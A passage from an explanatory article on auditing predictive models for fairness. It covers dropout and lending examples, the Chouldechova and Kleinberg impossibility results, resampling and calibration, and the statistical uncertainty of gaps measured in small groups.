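| Dropped out, flagged | 465 | 210 |
| Stayed | 380 | 720 |
| Stayed, flagged | 116 | 53 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 7% |

Among students who stay enrolled, debtors are about four times as likely as non-debtors to be falsely flagged as likely to drop out. An auditor who checked only false positive rates would probably blame the model, while one who checked only precision and true positive rates would find nothing wrong.

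The gap in false positive rates also depends on how the auditor codes the outcome. If the auditor excludes students who are still enrolled, the base rates become 76% and about 34%. With the same precision and true positive rate, the false positive rates are then 59% and 10%.

If the college insists on equal false positive rates, something else has to change.

| Change | Debtors: TPR | Debtors: precision | Others: TPR | Others: precision |
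|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Cut debtors' FPR to 7%, keep their precision | 18% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Cut debtors' FPR to 7%, keep their TPR | 75% | 94% | 75% | 80% |
| Raise others' FPR to 31%, keep their TPR | 75% | 80% | 75% | 49% |

Keeping the debtors' true positive rate at 75% would require a much better model for predicting which debtors will leave. With the existing model, the college can only raise the threshold for debtors, which removes correct flags along with wrong ones. If the scores of debtors who leave and debtors who stay follow bell curves of equal width, precision would rise to about 90%, but the true positive rate would fall to about 39%, so the college would miss about three in five of the debtors who drop out. Raising the other students' false positive rate instead would be worse, because it would add false alarms without helping anyone.

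### The impossibility results

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found a false positive rate of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, with false negative rates of 28% and 48% (as reported by Chhun and colleagues). The company behind COMPAS replied that its high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these numbers, the identity gives precisions of roughly 62% and 59%, so both sides had described the score correctly.

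Chouldechova showed that if two groups have different base rates, a model with equal precision in both cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both. The exception is a model whose flags are never wrong, since its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for predicted probabilities, without relying on a threshold. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, an equal average probability across the two groups for people with the outcome, and an equal average probability across the two groups for people without it. A model can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

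A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average probability that the model gives to students who drop out, and *y* the average it gives to those who stay. In a calibrated model, the average over the whole group equals the base rate:

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, and so *y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the odds on the right must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0). Suppose the students who stay get an average score of 0.20 in both groups. A calibrated model must then give an average score of 0.88 to debtors who leave and 0.49 to other students who leave.

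Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The conflict is therefore small when base rates are close. In the 667 engineering students studied by Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues, 43% of men and 41% of women dropped out. With the same precision and true positive rate as in the debtor example, the false positive rates would be 14% for men and 13% for women, which hardly differ. Among foreign students, 58% dropped out, compared with 41% of nationals, and the false positive rates would be 26% and 13%.

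Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues tried to keep their model calibrated while equalising the average for students who stay. They report that this largely worked for most groups, which is consistent with the theorem because they did not try to equalise the other average.

Auditors can use the same algebra to quickly check a claim that a model is calibrated. Before the correction, the calibrated dropout model in that study gave an average probability of 0.42 to students who stayed and 0.64 to those who left. The ratio *y*/(1 − *x*) is 0.42/0.36, which implies a base rate of 54%, but only 43% of the study's students dropped out. Unless the cohorts in the test set left much more often than the rest, the model overstates the risk.

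### What a demographic parity gap contains

A group's flag rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, so it depends on how the group behaves as well as on how the model treats it. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 10% for debtors and other students alike. It flags 50% of debtors and 28% of the others. The gap is 22 points even though the model's error rates are identical. In general, a model with equal error rates has a gap of

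(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

which here is 0.34 × 0.65. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the model flags dropouts no more often than it flags everyone else, in which case it is useless.

An auditor can estimate how much of a gap in flag rates comes from different base rates. In the equal-precision example, the model flags 58% of debtors and 26% of the others, a gap of 32 points. If the others had the debtors' base rate but kept their own error rates, the model would flag 49% of them. That attributes 23 points of the gap to the difference in outcomes and 9 to the difference in error rates. If the calculation instead gives debtors the others' base rate, it attributes 15 points to outcomes and 17 to error rates. Both calculations are legitimate, so an auditor who reports only one should say which.

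A gap of zero is just as hard to interpret. Chhun and colleagues point out that a bank could achieve demographic parity by approving a random half of each group, without checking whether anyone could repay.

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) describes a compromise called conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates only among applicants in the same risk class, such as people with similar incomes, job tenure and credit histories. This removes much of the real difference in risk from the comparison, but it can also hide some unfairness, for example if one group has thin credit histories because lenders turned its members away in the past.

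### Why one standard can produce different default rates

A higher default rate among one group's approved borrowers does not prove that the lender held that group to a lower standard. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. They imagine a lender that estimates every applicant's risk perfectly and approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%.

Suppose a lender estimates default risk accurately and approves every applicant whose risk is below 10%. Among the approved applicants, half of group A have a 2% risk and half have a 4% risk, while half of group B have a 6% risk and half have a 9% risk. Group A's default rate will be about 3% and group B's about 7.5%, even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone. Economists call this problem inframarginality. The default rate is an average over everyone approved, so it can differ between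 groups even when the lender uses the same cut-off for applicants at the margin, whose risk is close to 10%.

Equal default rates can hide a double standard for the same reason. Suppose the lender approves group B applicants only if their risk is below 5%, and all those approved have a risk of 3%. Both groups then default at 3%, but the comparison leaves out the group B applicants with a 9% risk, whom the lender would have approved if they were in group A.

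A college's flags have the same problem. With a threshold of 0.5, if most flagged debtors had a probability near 0.9 and most other flagged students had one near 0.6, precision would be about 90% for debtors and 60% for the others, even if every probability were right. Chouldechova points out more generally that a calibrated score can have different precision across groups at a given threshold.

Comparing people with similar predicted probabilities, especially those near the cut-off, is better, but there may be few of them. When a lender sets interest rates by risk, Coots and colleagues compare profits instead. If the lender has priced each loan accurately and doesn't demand extra profit for taking risks, loans to every group should earn about the same return.

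### Rare outcomes

When the outcome is rare, a model can be highly accurate and still find almost none of the people it is meant to find. For example, if 300 of 10,000 loans (3%) end in default, a calibrated model might give 500 borrowers a 25% probability of default and the other 9,500 about 1.8%.

| Threshold | Borrowers flagged | Defaulters found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 of 300 | 97.0% |
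| 0.2 | 500 | 125 of 300 | 94.5% |

Many software packages use a threshold of 0.5 unless the developer changes it. Here nobody reaches it, so the model flags no one and has the higher accuracy of the two. It also looks perfectly fair, because every group has a flag rate, a true positive rate and a false positive rate of zero. A less extreme version occurs when a threshold of 0.5 flags some people in the group with the higher base rate and almost nobody in the other. The true positive rates then differ widely, and a lower threshold might close much of the gap. (Rare outcomes also leave few cases to count, which makes every rate less certain.)

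Many developers respond by changing the training data so that both outcomes are equally common. They may delete cases of the common outcome (undersampling), duplicate cases of the rare one (oversampling) or use SMOTE, which creates artificial cases of the rare outcome. SMOTE picks a real case and one of its nearest neighbours with the same outcome, then places a new case somewhere on the line between them. Such resampling is very common. The literature search for *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found 14,738 records of work applying existing resampling methods to specific problems.

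A model trained on data rebalanced to make a rare outcome more common overstates that outcome's probability. Raising a 3% base rate to 50% by duplicating cases multiplies the predicted odds by 97/3, or about 32. For a borrower with a true default risk of 10%, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3.6 to 1, giving a predicted probability of 78%. If the lender then applied a cost-based threshold of 0.2, it would refuse everyone with a true risk above 0.8%. In this idealised case, a threshold of 50% after rebalancing selects the same people as a threshold of 3% before it, so the developer could have lowered the threshold instead of distorting the probabilities.

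In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured how much resampling harms calibration on five public datasets, including German credit data. Liu used expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual rates across ten bands of predictions.

| Training method | Average over five datasets | German credit data |
|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.100 |
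| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.181 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic recalibration | 0.025 | 0.043 |

Recalibration fits a curve that converts the model's scores into probabilities, using real data that the model did not train on. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic recalibration allows any curve that never falls. Platt scaling did slightly better on average. Dividing the odds by a known factor can correct the probabilities after undersampling, but Liu found that this does not work for SMOTE, because the artificial cases also change what a typical case looks like.

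SMOTE did little harm in this study, but four of the five datasets were only mildly unbalanced, with two or three common cases for each rare one. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-examined published clinical risk models, reports that rebalancing often damaged calibration, sometimes dramatically. It recommends against routine rebalancing when the purpose is to produce probabilities, and warns that recalibration may not undo all the harm.

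Liu's results give little reason to resample and then recalibrate. After SMOTE and Platt scaling, the models ranked cases about as well as models without resampling (an area under the ROC curve of 0.848 against 0.850). Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so SMOTE may not have contributed to the improvement in calibration. A college or lender that resamples should check the recalibrated probabilities separately for each group, because a calibration curve fitted to everyone mostly reflects the majority group.

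### Which metric to prefer

Researchers and regulators disagree about which standard to give up when base rates differ. Chhun and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 loan applicants, where 80 applicants in group A and 50 in group B would repay. The rates below come from their counts.

| Standard imposed | Approved (A, B) | Good borrowers refused (A, B) | Defaults among approved (A, B) |
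|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 60, 60 | 25%, 0% | 0%, 17% |
| Error-rate parity | 74, 50 | 10%, 10% | 3%, 10% |
| Equal predictive values | 80, 40 | 5%, 24% | 5%, 5% |

Equal predictive values mean that approvals are equally reliable in both groups, and so are refusals. The example illustrates well who gains and loses under each standard, but it doesn't show how large the losses are, because the bank in the demographic parity row can tell exactly who will repay, while the banks in the other rows make mistakes.

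The best argument for demographic parity is that it doesn't rely on recorded outcomes, so a lender can compute it for every applicant, including those it refused. Parity also makes sense if past discrimination explains why one group seems riskier. In the lending example, though, a lender that satisfies parity refuses a quarter of group A's good borrowers and lends to ten people in group B who will default, and those loans may leave the ten worse off.

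Flagging the same share of each group works even less well at a college. Suppose advisers can meet with 30% of students, and the college flags 30% of debtors and 30% of other students. Since 62% of debtors drop out, even a perfect model would miss more than half of those dropouts, though it could find every dropout among the other students.

Error-rate parity has strong moral appeal because it compares people with the same actual outcome. If students who stay get higher risk scores in one group than in another, Kleinberg and colleagues write that they have "done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Hurlin and colleagues cite a comparison of the three standards in credit scoring that recommends error-rate parity because it accounts for differences between groups in the cost of errors. When a college uses predictions to offer help, equal true positive rates mean that struggling students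 have the same chance of being flagged in either group.

The main objection to equalising error rates is that it usually requires a different threshold for each group. A lender would then approve one applicant and refuse another with the same risk because they belong to different groups. Coots and colleagues note that using race or gender in a risk model would violate US fair lending law, and separate thresholds would probably face the same challenge. The objection is weaker at a college, where a lower threshold for some students means extra offers of help. A lender also cannot measure error rates for applicants it refused.

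Calibration lets a decision-maker interpret a score without knowing the person's group. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that without it, the decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities needs calibration, because otherwise it will overcharge some groups and undercharge others.

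But a calibrated model can still be bad. A college could give every debtor a 62% probability of dropping out and every other student 28%, and both figures would be calibrated. With a threshold of 50%, it would flag every debtor and nobody else, missing 78% of the students who drop out. A related standard, equal predictive values, can also exclude people who qualify. In the lending example, meeting this standard means refusing 24% of good borrowers in group B and 5% in group A.

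Chhun and colleagues, whose paper does not state the French supervisor's official position, suggest that a firm choose by asking three questions.

1. **Does the law require demographic parity?** They conclude that French and EU law does not appear to require it in finance. Even the ban on pricing insurance by gender restricts only what goes into a model, and average prices for men and women may still differ.
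2. **Do the groups differ substantially in risk?** If so, they advise against demographic parity. They lean towards error-rate parity if the difference mainly reflects past injustice, and towards equal predictive values if it reflects risk factors that the firm considers legitimate.
3. **Which kind of reliability matters more?** A lender worried about bad loans should favour equal predictive values, and one worried about excluding good borrowers should favour error-rate parity. (The English text prints "sufficiency", the name for equal predictive values, in both places, but the surrounding argument makes the intended meaning clear.)

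The second question requires the hardest judgement, and statistics cannot settle it. Still, the reasoning applies well to both cases here. A college should check true positive rates first, then calibration, so that advisers can trust the scores. A lender should start with calibration and also report how often it refuses good borrowers in each group, including an estimate for the applicants it turned down. Both should investigate any demographic parity gap.

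### When the recorded outcome reflects past unfairness

Auditors who check error-rate parity or calibration treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Chhun and colleagues object that a default may partly reflect earlier decisions, such as who got credit and on what terms. If a lender charged one group higher interest, some people in that group may have defaulted because of it. A model trained on those loans will be calibrated, and the lender may use it to justify charging the group more again.

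The same can happen at a college. At Portalegre, the penalties for unpaid fees may have caused some of the recorded dropouts. Suppose the penalties account for 12 percentage points of the debtors' 62% dropout rate. Without them, the dropout rate would be 50%, and the debtors' false positive rate in the earlier example would be 19% instead of 31%. The fee rules would then have caused part of a gap that seemed mathematically unavoidable.

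How much this matters depends on what the institution does with the prediction. A college that wants to help should flag students who are at risk of leaving, even when the fee rules are the cause. It should also reconsider those rules, since changing the model's threshold won't fix them. The objection is more serious for a lender, because refusing a loan can deepen the disadvantage that made the applicant look risky.

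Auditors can test how much their findings depend on how the outcome was recorded by repeating the audit with another defensible outcome. A college could leave out students who transferred or were suspended over fees, and a lender could compare borrowers who had similar loan terms. If the gap between groups changes a lot, auditors should report both results and explain what the outcome column counts.

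## Small groups and the uncertainty of a measured gap

Different base rates produce gaps between groups however many people an auditor tests. Chance also produces gaps, and they tend to be larger when a group is small. A 20% test set from the Portuguese data contains about ten special-needs students. If four of them dropped out and the model flagged three of those four, the true positive rate would be 75%, but changing one of the four predictions would make it 50% or 100%.

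### A confidence interval from four dropouts

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The simplest version, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate *p̂*. The standard error is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), and *n* is 4 here because only dropouts count towards a true positive rate. The resulting interval is 33% to 117%, which includes impossible rates above 100%. If the model had flagged all four dropouts, the standard error would be zero and the interval would shrink to exactly 100%, wrongly implying that a sample of four leaves no uncertainty.

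The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that a standard test would not reject given the observed result, and with *z* = 1.96 its formula is

centre = (*p̂* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = [*z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*)] × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

For three out of four, the centre is (0.75 + 0.480)/1.960 = 0.628, and the half-width is (1.96/1.960) × √(0.0469 + 0.0600) = 0.327. The interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.95, so the model might find fewer than a third of disabled dropouts or nearly all of them. This interval covers only sampling error and does not account for disabled students whom the column does not record as disabled.

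### The smallest gap a test can find

Debtors are a much larger group. A 20% test set would hold about 62 debtors who dropped out and 222 other dropouts. If the model's true positive rate is near 75% in both groups, the standard error of the gap between them is

√(0.75 × 0.25/62 + 0.75 × 0.25/222) = 0.062

A measured gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.062, or 12 percentage points. But if the true gap were exactly 12 points, chance would push the measured gap below that line about half the time. Auditors usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. That requires a true gap larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

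(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.062 = 0.174

The minimum detectable difference is about 17 percentage points. If the model really found 75% of dropouts without debt but only 60% of those with debt, an audit would miss the gap in about four samples out of ten.

Low power also inflates the gaps that an audit finds. If the true gap is 5 points but a measured gap must exceed 12 points to reach significance, every significant result will be more than twice the true size.

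The same formula gives a minimum detectable difference of about 61 points for the four special-needs dropouts, although the approximation is poor for so few people. Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many people, so detecting a 10-point gap would take about 150 special-needs dropouts, even with an unlimited number of other dropouts for comparison. If 40% of special-needs students drop out, the test set would need about 370 special-needs students instead of ten.

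### Bootstrap, permutation and Bayesian methods

Some fairness measures have no simple formula for their standard error. With a bootstrap, the auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the test set, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the gap. The auditor repeats this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

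The bootstrap works well for large groups but can't produce variation that the original sample lacks. If the model flagged all four special-needs dropouts, every resample that included any of them would also show a detection rate of 100%. If the auditor resamples the whole test set of about 885 students, roughly one resample in 55 will contain no special-needs dropouts, leaving the rate undefined. Resampling each group and outcome separately prevents undefined values, but the estimate is still based on four people.

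A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the special-needs label among the 284 dropouts in the test set and recalculates the gap each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Suppose the model identified one of the four dropouts with special needs and 210 of the other 280. The gap would be 50 percentage points, but the p-value would be just over 0.05. With the same result for the other 280, the gap would be significant at the 0.05 level only if the model missed all four dropouts with special needs.

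A permutation test can also raise false alarms for measures such as precision. Shuffling treats the groups as alike in every respect, whereas the auditor wants to know only whether one measure is equal. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) address this in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging models, by dividing each gap by its standard error before comparing it with the shuffled gaps. This correction needs a reasonable estimate of the standard error, which a tiny group can't provide.

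A Bayesian estimate combines the test results with a prior, a description of which rates were plausible beforehand. For a true positive rate, the prior can be expressed as imaginary students added to the real ones. A flat prior adds one dropout whom the model found and one whom it missed. If the model found three of four real dropouts, the estimate is 4/6, or 67%, with a 95% credible interval from 28% to 95%. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in that range.

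A stronger prior gives a narrower interval, but the extra precision comes from the prior. Suppose the auditor bases a prior on results for other students, equivalent to 15 dropouts found and five missed. The interval narrows to between 56% and 90%. But if the model had found only one of the four real dropouts, the estimate would still be 67%. A prior based on other students largely assumes that the model works about as well for this group as for others, which is what the auditor is trying to check.

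In *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) compared these approaches on artificial data with six groups, the smallest of which made up 5% of the rows. They set the ratio between the highest and lowest group outcome rates at 19 and measured how closely each approach estimated it. The Bayesian estimate had the smallest error at every sample size. In small samples the bootstrap did slightly worse than a direct calculation, because some resamples contained few or no members of the smallest group.

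### Using more of the data

Cross-validation lets the auditor test the model on all 51 special-needs students. The auditor splits the data into five parts, trains a model on four and uses it to predict the fifth, then repeats this for each part so that every student has a prediction from a model that was not trained on their data. If the models found 15 of about 20 special-needs dropouts, the Wilson interval for that share would run from 0.53 to 0.89. The minimum detectable difference for debtors would fall from 17 points to about 8.

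Those figures come from five slightly different models, so they are evidence about the method of building models rather than the model in use. The five models also share most of their training data, which can make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. A random split mixes the years, so it is a weaker test than predicting a new cohort from old ones. A college that bought a finished model can't retrain it, but it can combine test results from several years if the model and the disability column have stayed the same.

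Another approach is to estimate a small group's rate partly from related groups. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, do this in four steps:

1. They calculate the ordinary rate for each group, such as the false negative rate for Hispanic women over 80.
2. They fit a regression that predicts these rates from race, age band, gender and other facts about the groups, with a separate term for each exact combination. Larger groups get more weight.
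3. They add a penalty that pulls the regression's coefficients towards zero. With no penalty, the regression reproduces the ordinary rates, and with a very heavy one it gives every group the same rate.
4. They use cross-validation to choose a penalty between these extremes.

Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew each group's true rates, then drew 20 samples of 5,000 from it. Dividing by race, age and gender gave 32 groups. Eight of these had fewer than ten patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

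Structured regression improved most on the ordinary rates in groups of at most 25, where its estimates were much more accurate across six performance measures. Two older methods that also pull group rates towards an average, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, did about as well overall, though structured regression tended to be the best of the three for small groups. Its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to having about 56% more data, which is useful, but four dropouts would still be far less informative than 150. Structured regression also needs several related groups, so it can do little with a single yes/no disability column.

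Pulling rates towards an average can hide a real problem in an unusual group. The empirical Bayes formula makes this easy to see:

estimate = average + [*τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (group's rate − average)

Here *τ* is the spread of the groups' true rates and *σ* is the standard error of this group's rate. Suppose the average true positive rate is 75%, *τ* is 5 points and the model finds one of four special-needs dropouts. With four people, *σ* is about 22 points, so the formula moves the estimate only 5% of the way from the average to the observed 25%, giving 72%. With 100 dropouts and the same observed rate, the estimate would be 46%. These estimates are more accurate across many groups, but an auditor who reported only the 72% would hide the fact that the model missed three of the four dropouts.

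Even with structured regression, null results need to be interpreted cautiously. Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences in false negative rates between the hospital groups, but they attributed this to small samples rather than equal performance because the intervals were so wide.

They also show why auditors should count people instead of rows. In speech-recognition data with 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers, treating every recording as independent produced strong evidence of an error pattern specific to combinations of race and gender. Averaging each speaker's recordings first removed that evidence. Auditors could make the same mistake with OULAD, where one student can have several rows, and with loan records that include repeat borrowers.

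Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, use a different identity to draw on the rest of the data:

group's miss rate = overall miss rate × (group's share of missed cases / group's share of all cases)

In the opening example of an invented college, the model missed 66 of 210 dropouts, or 31.4%. Disabled students were 12 of the 66 missed dropouts (18.2%) and 30 of all 210 (14.3%), so their miss rate was 31.4% × 18.2/14.3, or 40%. This formula alone adds no information, since dividing 12 by 30 also gives 40%. The gain in precision comes from estimating the two shares with regression models fitted to data on everyone, and sometimes to outside records that have no predictions or outcomes. For example, a college could use its wider student records to learn which kinds of students are likely to be disabled.

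In simulations with total samples of 100 to 2,000, Wastvedt and colleagues could calculate their new estimates for every group, while their earlier method sometimes had too few cases to do so. The new estimates also varied less from sample to sample. The new method assumes that group membership provides no information about the untreated outcome once the other columns are known. In the simulations, moderate violations of this assumption did little harm, but it is hard to defend if disabled students leave because of barriers that the college doesn't record.

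Merging small groups is simpler but often worse, because the average can hide a group for which the model works badly. A single disability column can hide differences between disabilities in the same way. Wastvedt and colleagues merged Asian, American Indian and other patients into one category in an audit of a COVID-19 model, and later concluded that the result was of little use. Merging makes sense when there is reason to expect the same error in each group, for example if the model penalises every student with a reduced course load.

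### Size-adaptive testing and its limits

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses different tests for large and small groups. It compares the share of a group that receives the favourable prediction with the share among everyone else, which requires four counts: the favourable and unfavourable predictions inside and outside the group.

If all four counts are at least 30, they use a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error, and they report a disparity if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If any count is smaller, they use a Dirichlet-multinomial estimate, a Bayesian method for several counts at once. This method adds one imaginary person to each of the four cells, draws thousands of sets of cell probabilities from the distribution implied by the combined counts, and calculates the gap for each set. They report a disparity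 if the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero.

The approach was tested on Adult, a dataset of American census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The table gives 95% intervals, in percentage points, for the gap in the share of people predicted to be high earners.

| Group | Members | Wald | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" race, under 18, female | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
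| Asian or Pacific Islander, over 65, male | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −20.3 to +7.3 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White, over 65, female | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The Wald and bootstrap intervals for the group of two girls are far too narrow. Both girls had the same prediction, so these methods assigned no uncertainty to the group's rate. For the two larger groups, all three methods give nearly the same intervals.

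The exact threshold for switching tests matters little. Across 20 random splits of the Adult dataset, the procedure found 1,159 disparities when it required at least one person in each cell, 1,098 when it required ten and 1,097 when it required 30.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated a resolution limit, the size below which a group is too small to show a disparity. If 30% of people overall receive the unfavourable prediction, the test finds a disadvantage in a group of ten only if at least six members receive it. If the overall share is 50%, at least nine must receive it. If the share is 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, all with the unfavourable prediction, because the probability that 35 people would all receive it by chance is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, the usual limit for each direction of a 5% test.

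When a college offers help to the students it flags, the unfavourable prediction is not being flagged. If the college flags 23% of students, as Centennial does, the same calculation implies that even when no one in a group is flagged, the group needs about 14 members before the test can show that the model flags them less often than other students, so ten special-needs students would be too few. Comparing true positive rates is even harder, because they are calculated only from the students who drop out.

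Size-adaptive testing is clearly better than a fixed threshold, such as treating any gap above 10 points as unfair. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the measured gap exceeded 10 points in about half of the random splits, while the size-adaptive test was inconclusive every time. But Ferrara and colleagues define a violation of parity as a statistically significant gap, so whether a gap counts as a violation depends on how much data the auditor has. A trivial gap in a very large group would count, while a serious one in a group of ten might not. Auditors would do better to treat the test result as evidence about a gap and judge separately whether the gap matters.

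A follow-up paper, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), replaces the yes-or-no result with a score called the significant excess. This is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A 15-point gap with an interval from 4 to 26 scores 4 points, while a 30-point gap with an interval from −5 to 65 scores zero.

The paper also introduces SAFER, a training method that mainly penalises a model for gaps that the training data support statistically. In the German credit data, the 500 training rows were divided into 32 groups averaging about 16 people, and almost none of the measured gaps were significant. SAFER kept the model's log loss, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the outcomes, at about 0.53. A version that penalised every gap raised it to 0.69, about the score of a model that gives everyone a 50% probability.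 This is good evidence that correcting random gaps can ruin a model. The paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can remain uncertified, in which case SAFER does little to correct it.

### How ABROCA grows by chance

ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, is especially easy to misread in small samples. If ROC(*t*) is a group's true positive rate when its false positive rate is *t*, then

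ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(*t*) − ROC₂(*t*)| d*t*

Because ABROCA uses the absolute value, it includes differences that would otherwise cancel out when the curves cross. The total area under each curve, its AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a random dropout above a random student who stayed. Two groups can have equal AUCs but a large ABROCA, for instance if the model is better for one group at high thresholds and for the other at low thresholds. But random variation in the curves doesn't cancel out either, so ABROCA is almost always above zero even when the model performs the same for both groups.

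Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured this effect with simulated data in which both groups had the same underlying ROC curve, with a true AUC of 0.8. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times, with equal-sized groups and evenly split outcomes.

| Rows in the test set | Median ABROCA with no true difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
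| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 test rows, the middle 95% of chance values began at 0.03. A researcher who mistook that range for an ordinary confidence interval would conclude that the model was biased, because the range excludes zero. Chance values were higher when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, and highest when both did. Data used in dropout audits by disability are often imbalanced in both ways.

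Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, found that ABROCA follows none of the standard distributions he tried. He proposed a permutation test, in which the auditor shuffles the group labels, recalculates ABROCA each time and counts how often the shuffled value exceeds the real one. When the groups have different base rates, shuffling the labels separately among dropouts and among students who stayed is safer, because each group then keeps its real number of dropouts.

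The test corrects for the inflation but often lacks power. In Borchers's simulations with 500 people in each group, it reached 80% power only for AUC differences of 0.1 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 test rows. When either the groups or the outcomes were split 90 to 10, power to detect a difference of 0.1 stayed low even with 2,000 rows. The Portuguese test set has about 885 rows, and special-needs students make up 1.2% of them, so an ABROCA value for that group would give almost no information about the model.

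Both studies use simple artificial data, so their exact thresholds won't apply to every real model. The upward bias comes from the absolute value in the formula, so it will affect audits of real models too.

### Many comparisons and intersectional groups

An auditor who makes enough comparisons will find a significant gap somewhere. If a model is fair in all of 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

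1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Picking the largest gap has a similar effect. The Centennial audit reported the largest gap among seven age bands. If each band's rate had a standard error of 3 points, the largest gap would average about 8 points even if the true rates were identical.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons, so each of 20 comparisons must reach a p-value of 0.0025. Two other methods are less strict:

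- **Holm–Bonferroni** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/20, the next with 2 × 0.05/20 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps.

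Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Only the first is significant under Holm–Bonferroni, but the first three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an initial search for gaps worth investigating, while Holm–Bonferroni is better for a public accusation. Both methods reduce statistical power. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons, the minimum detectable difference for debtors rises from 17 points to about 24.

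Auditors can make fewer comparisons by choosing the important ones before they see the results. Comparing each of seven age bands with everyone else takes seven tests, while comparing every pair takes 21. Sutariya and Petersen also avoid testing every pair but, unusually, they compare a group with people who differ from it in both age and gender. For example, they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This gives a sharp contrast but leaves out older women and younger men, so comparing young women with everyone else could show a different gap.

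Splitting people into intersectional groups adds comparisons and leaves fewer people in each group. Combining gender, debtor status and special needs gives eight groups. If debt and special needs are unrelated in the Portuguese data, only about six of the 4,424 students have both, and roughly one of those six is in the test set.

These groups are still worth examining because separate audits by gender and disability can miss a problem. Suppose the model finds 80% of dropouts among disabled men and non-disabled women, but 60% among disabled women and non-disabled men. If the four groups have equal numbers of dropouts, the true positive rate is 70% for men, women, disabled students and non-disabled students. Neither audit would show that the model does worse for disabled women than for disabled men.

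Structured regression partly solves this problem by letting the auditor test whether the separate effects of disability and gender account for the results of disabled women. If they do, most of the evidence comes from the larger groups. But finding an additional effect specific to disabled women takes about four times as many people as finding an overall gender gap of the same size, assuming the groups are equal in size.

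### Whether to set a minimum group size

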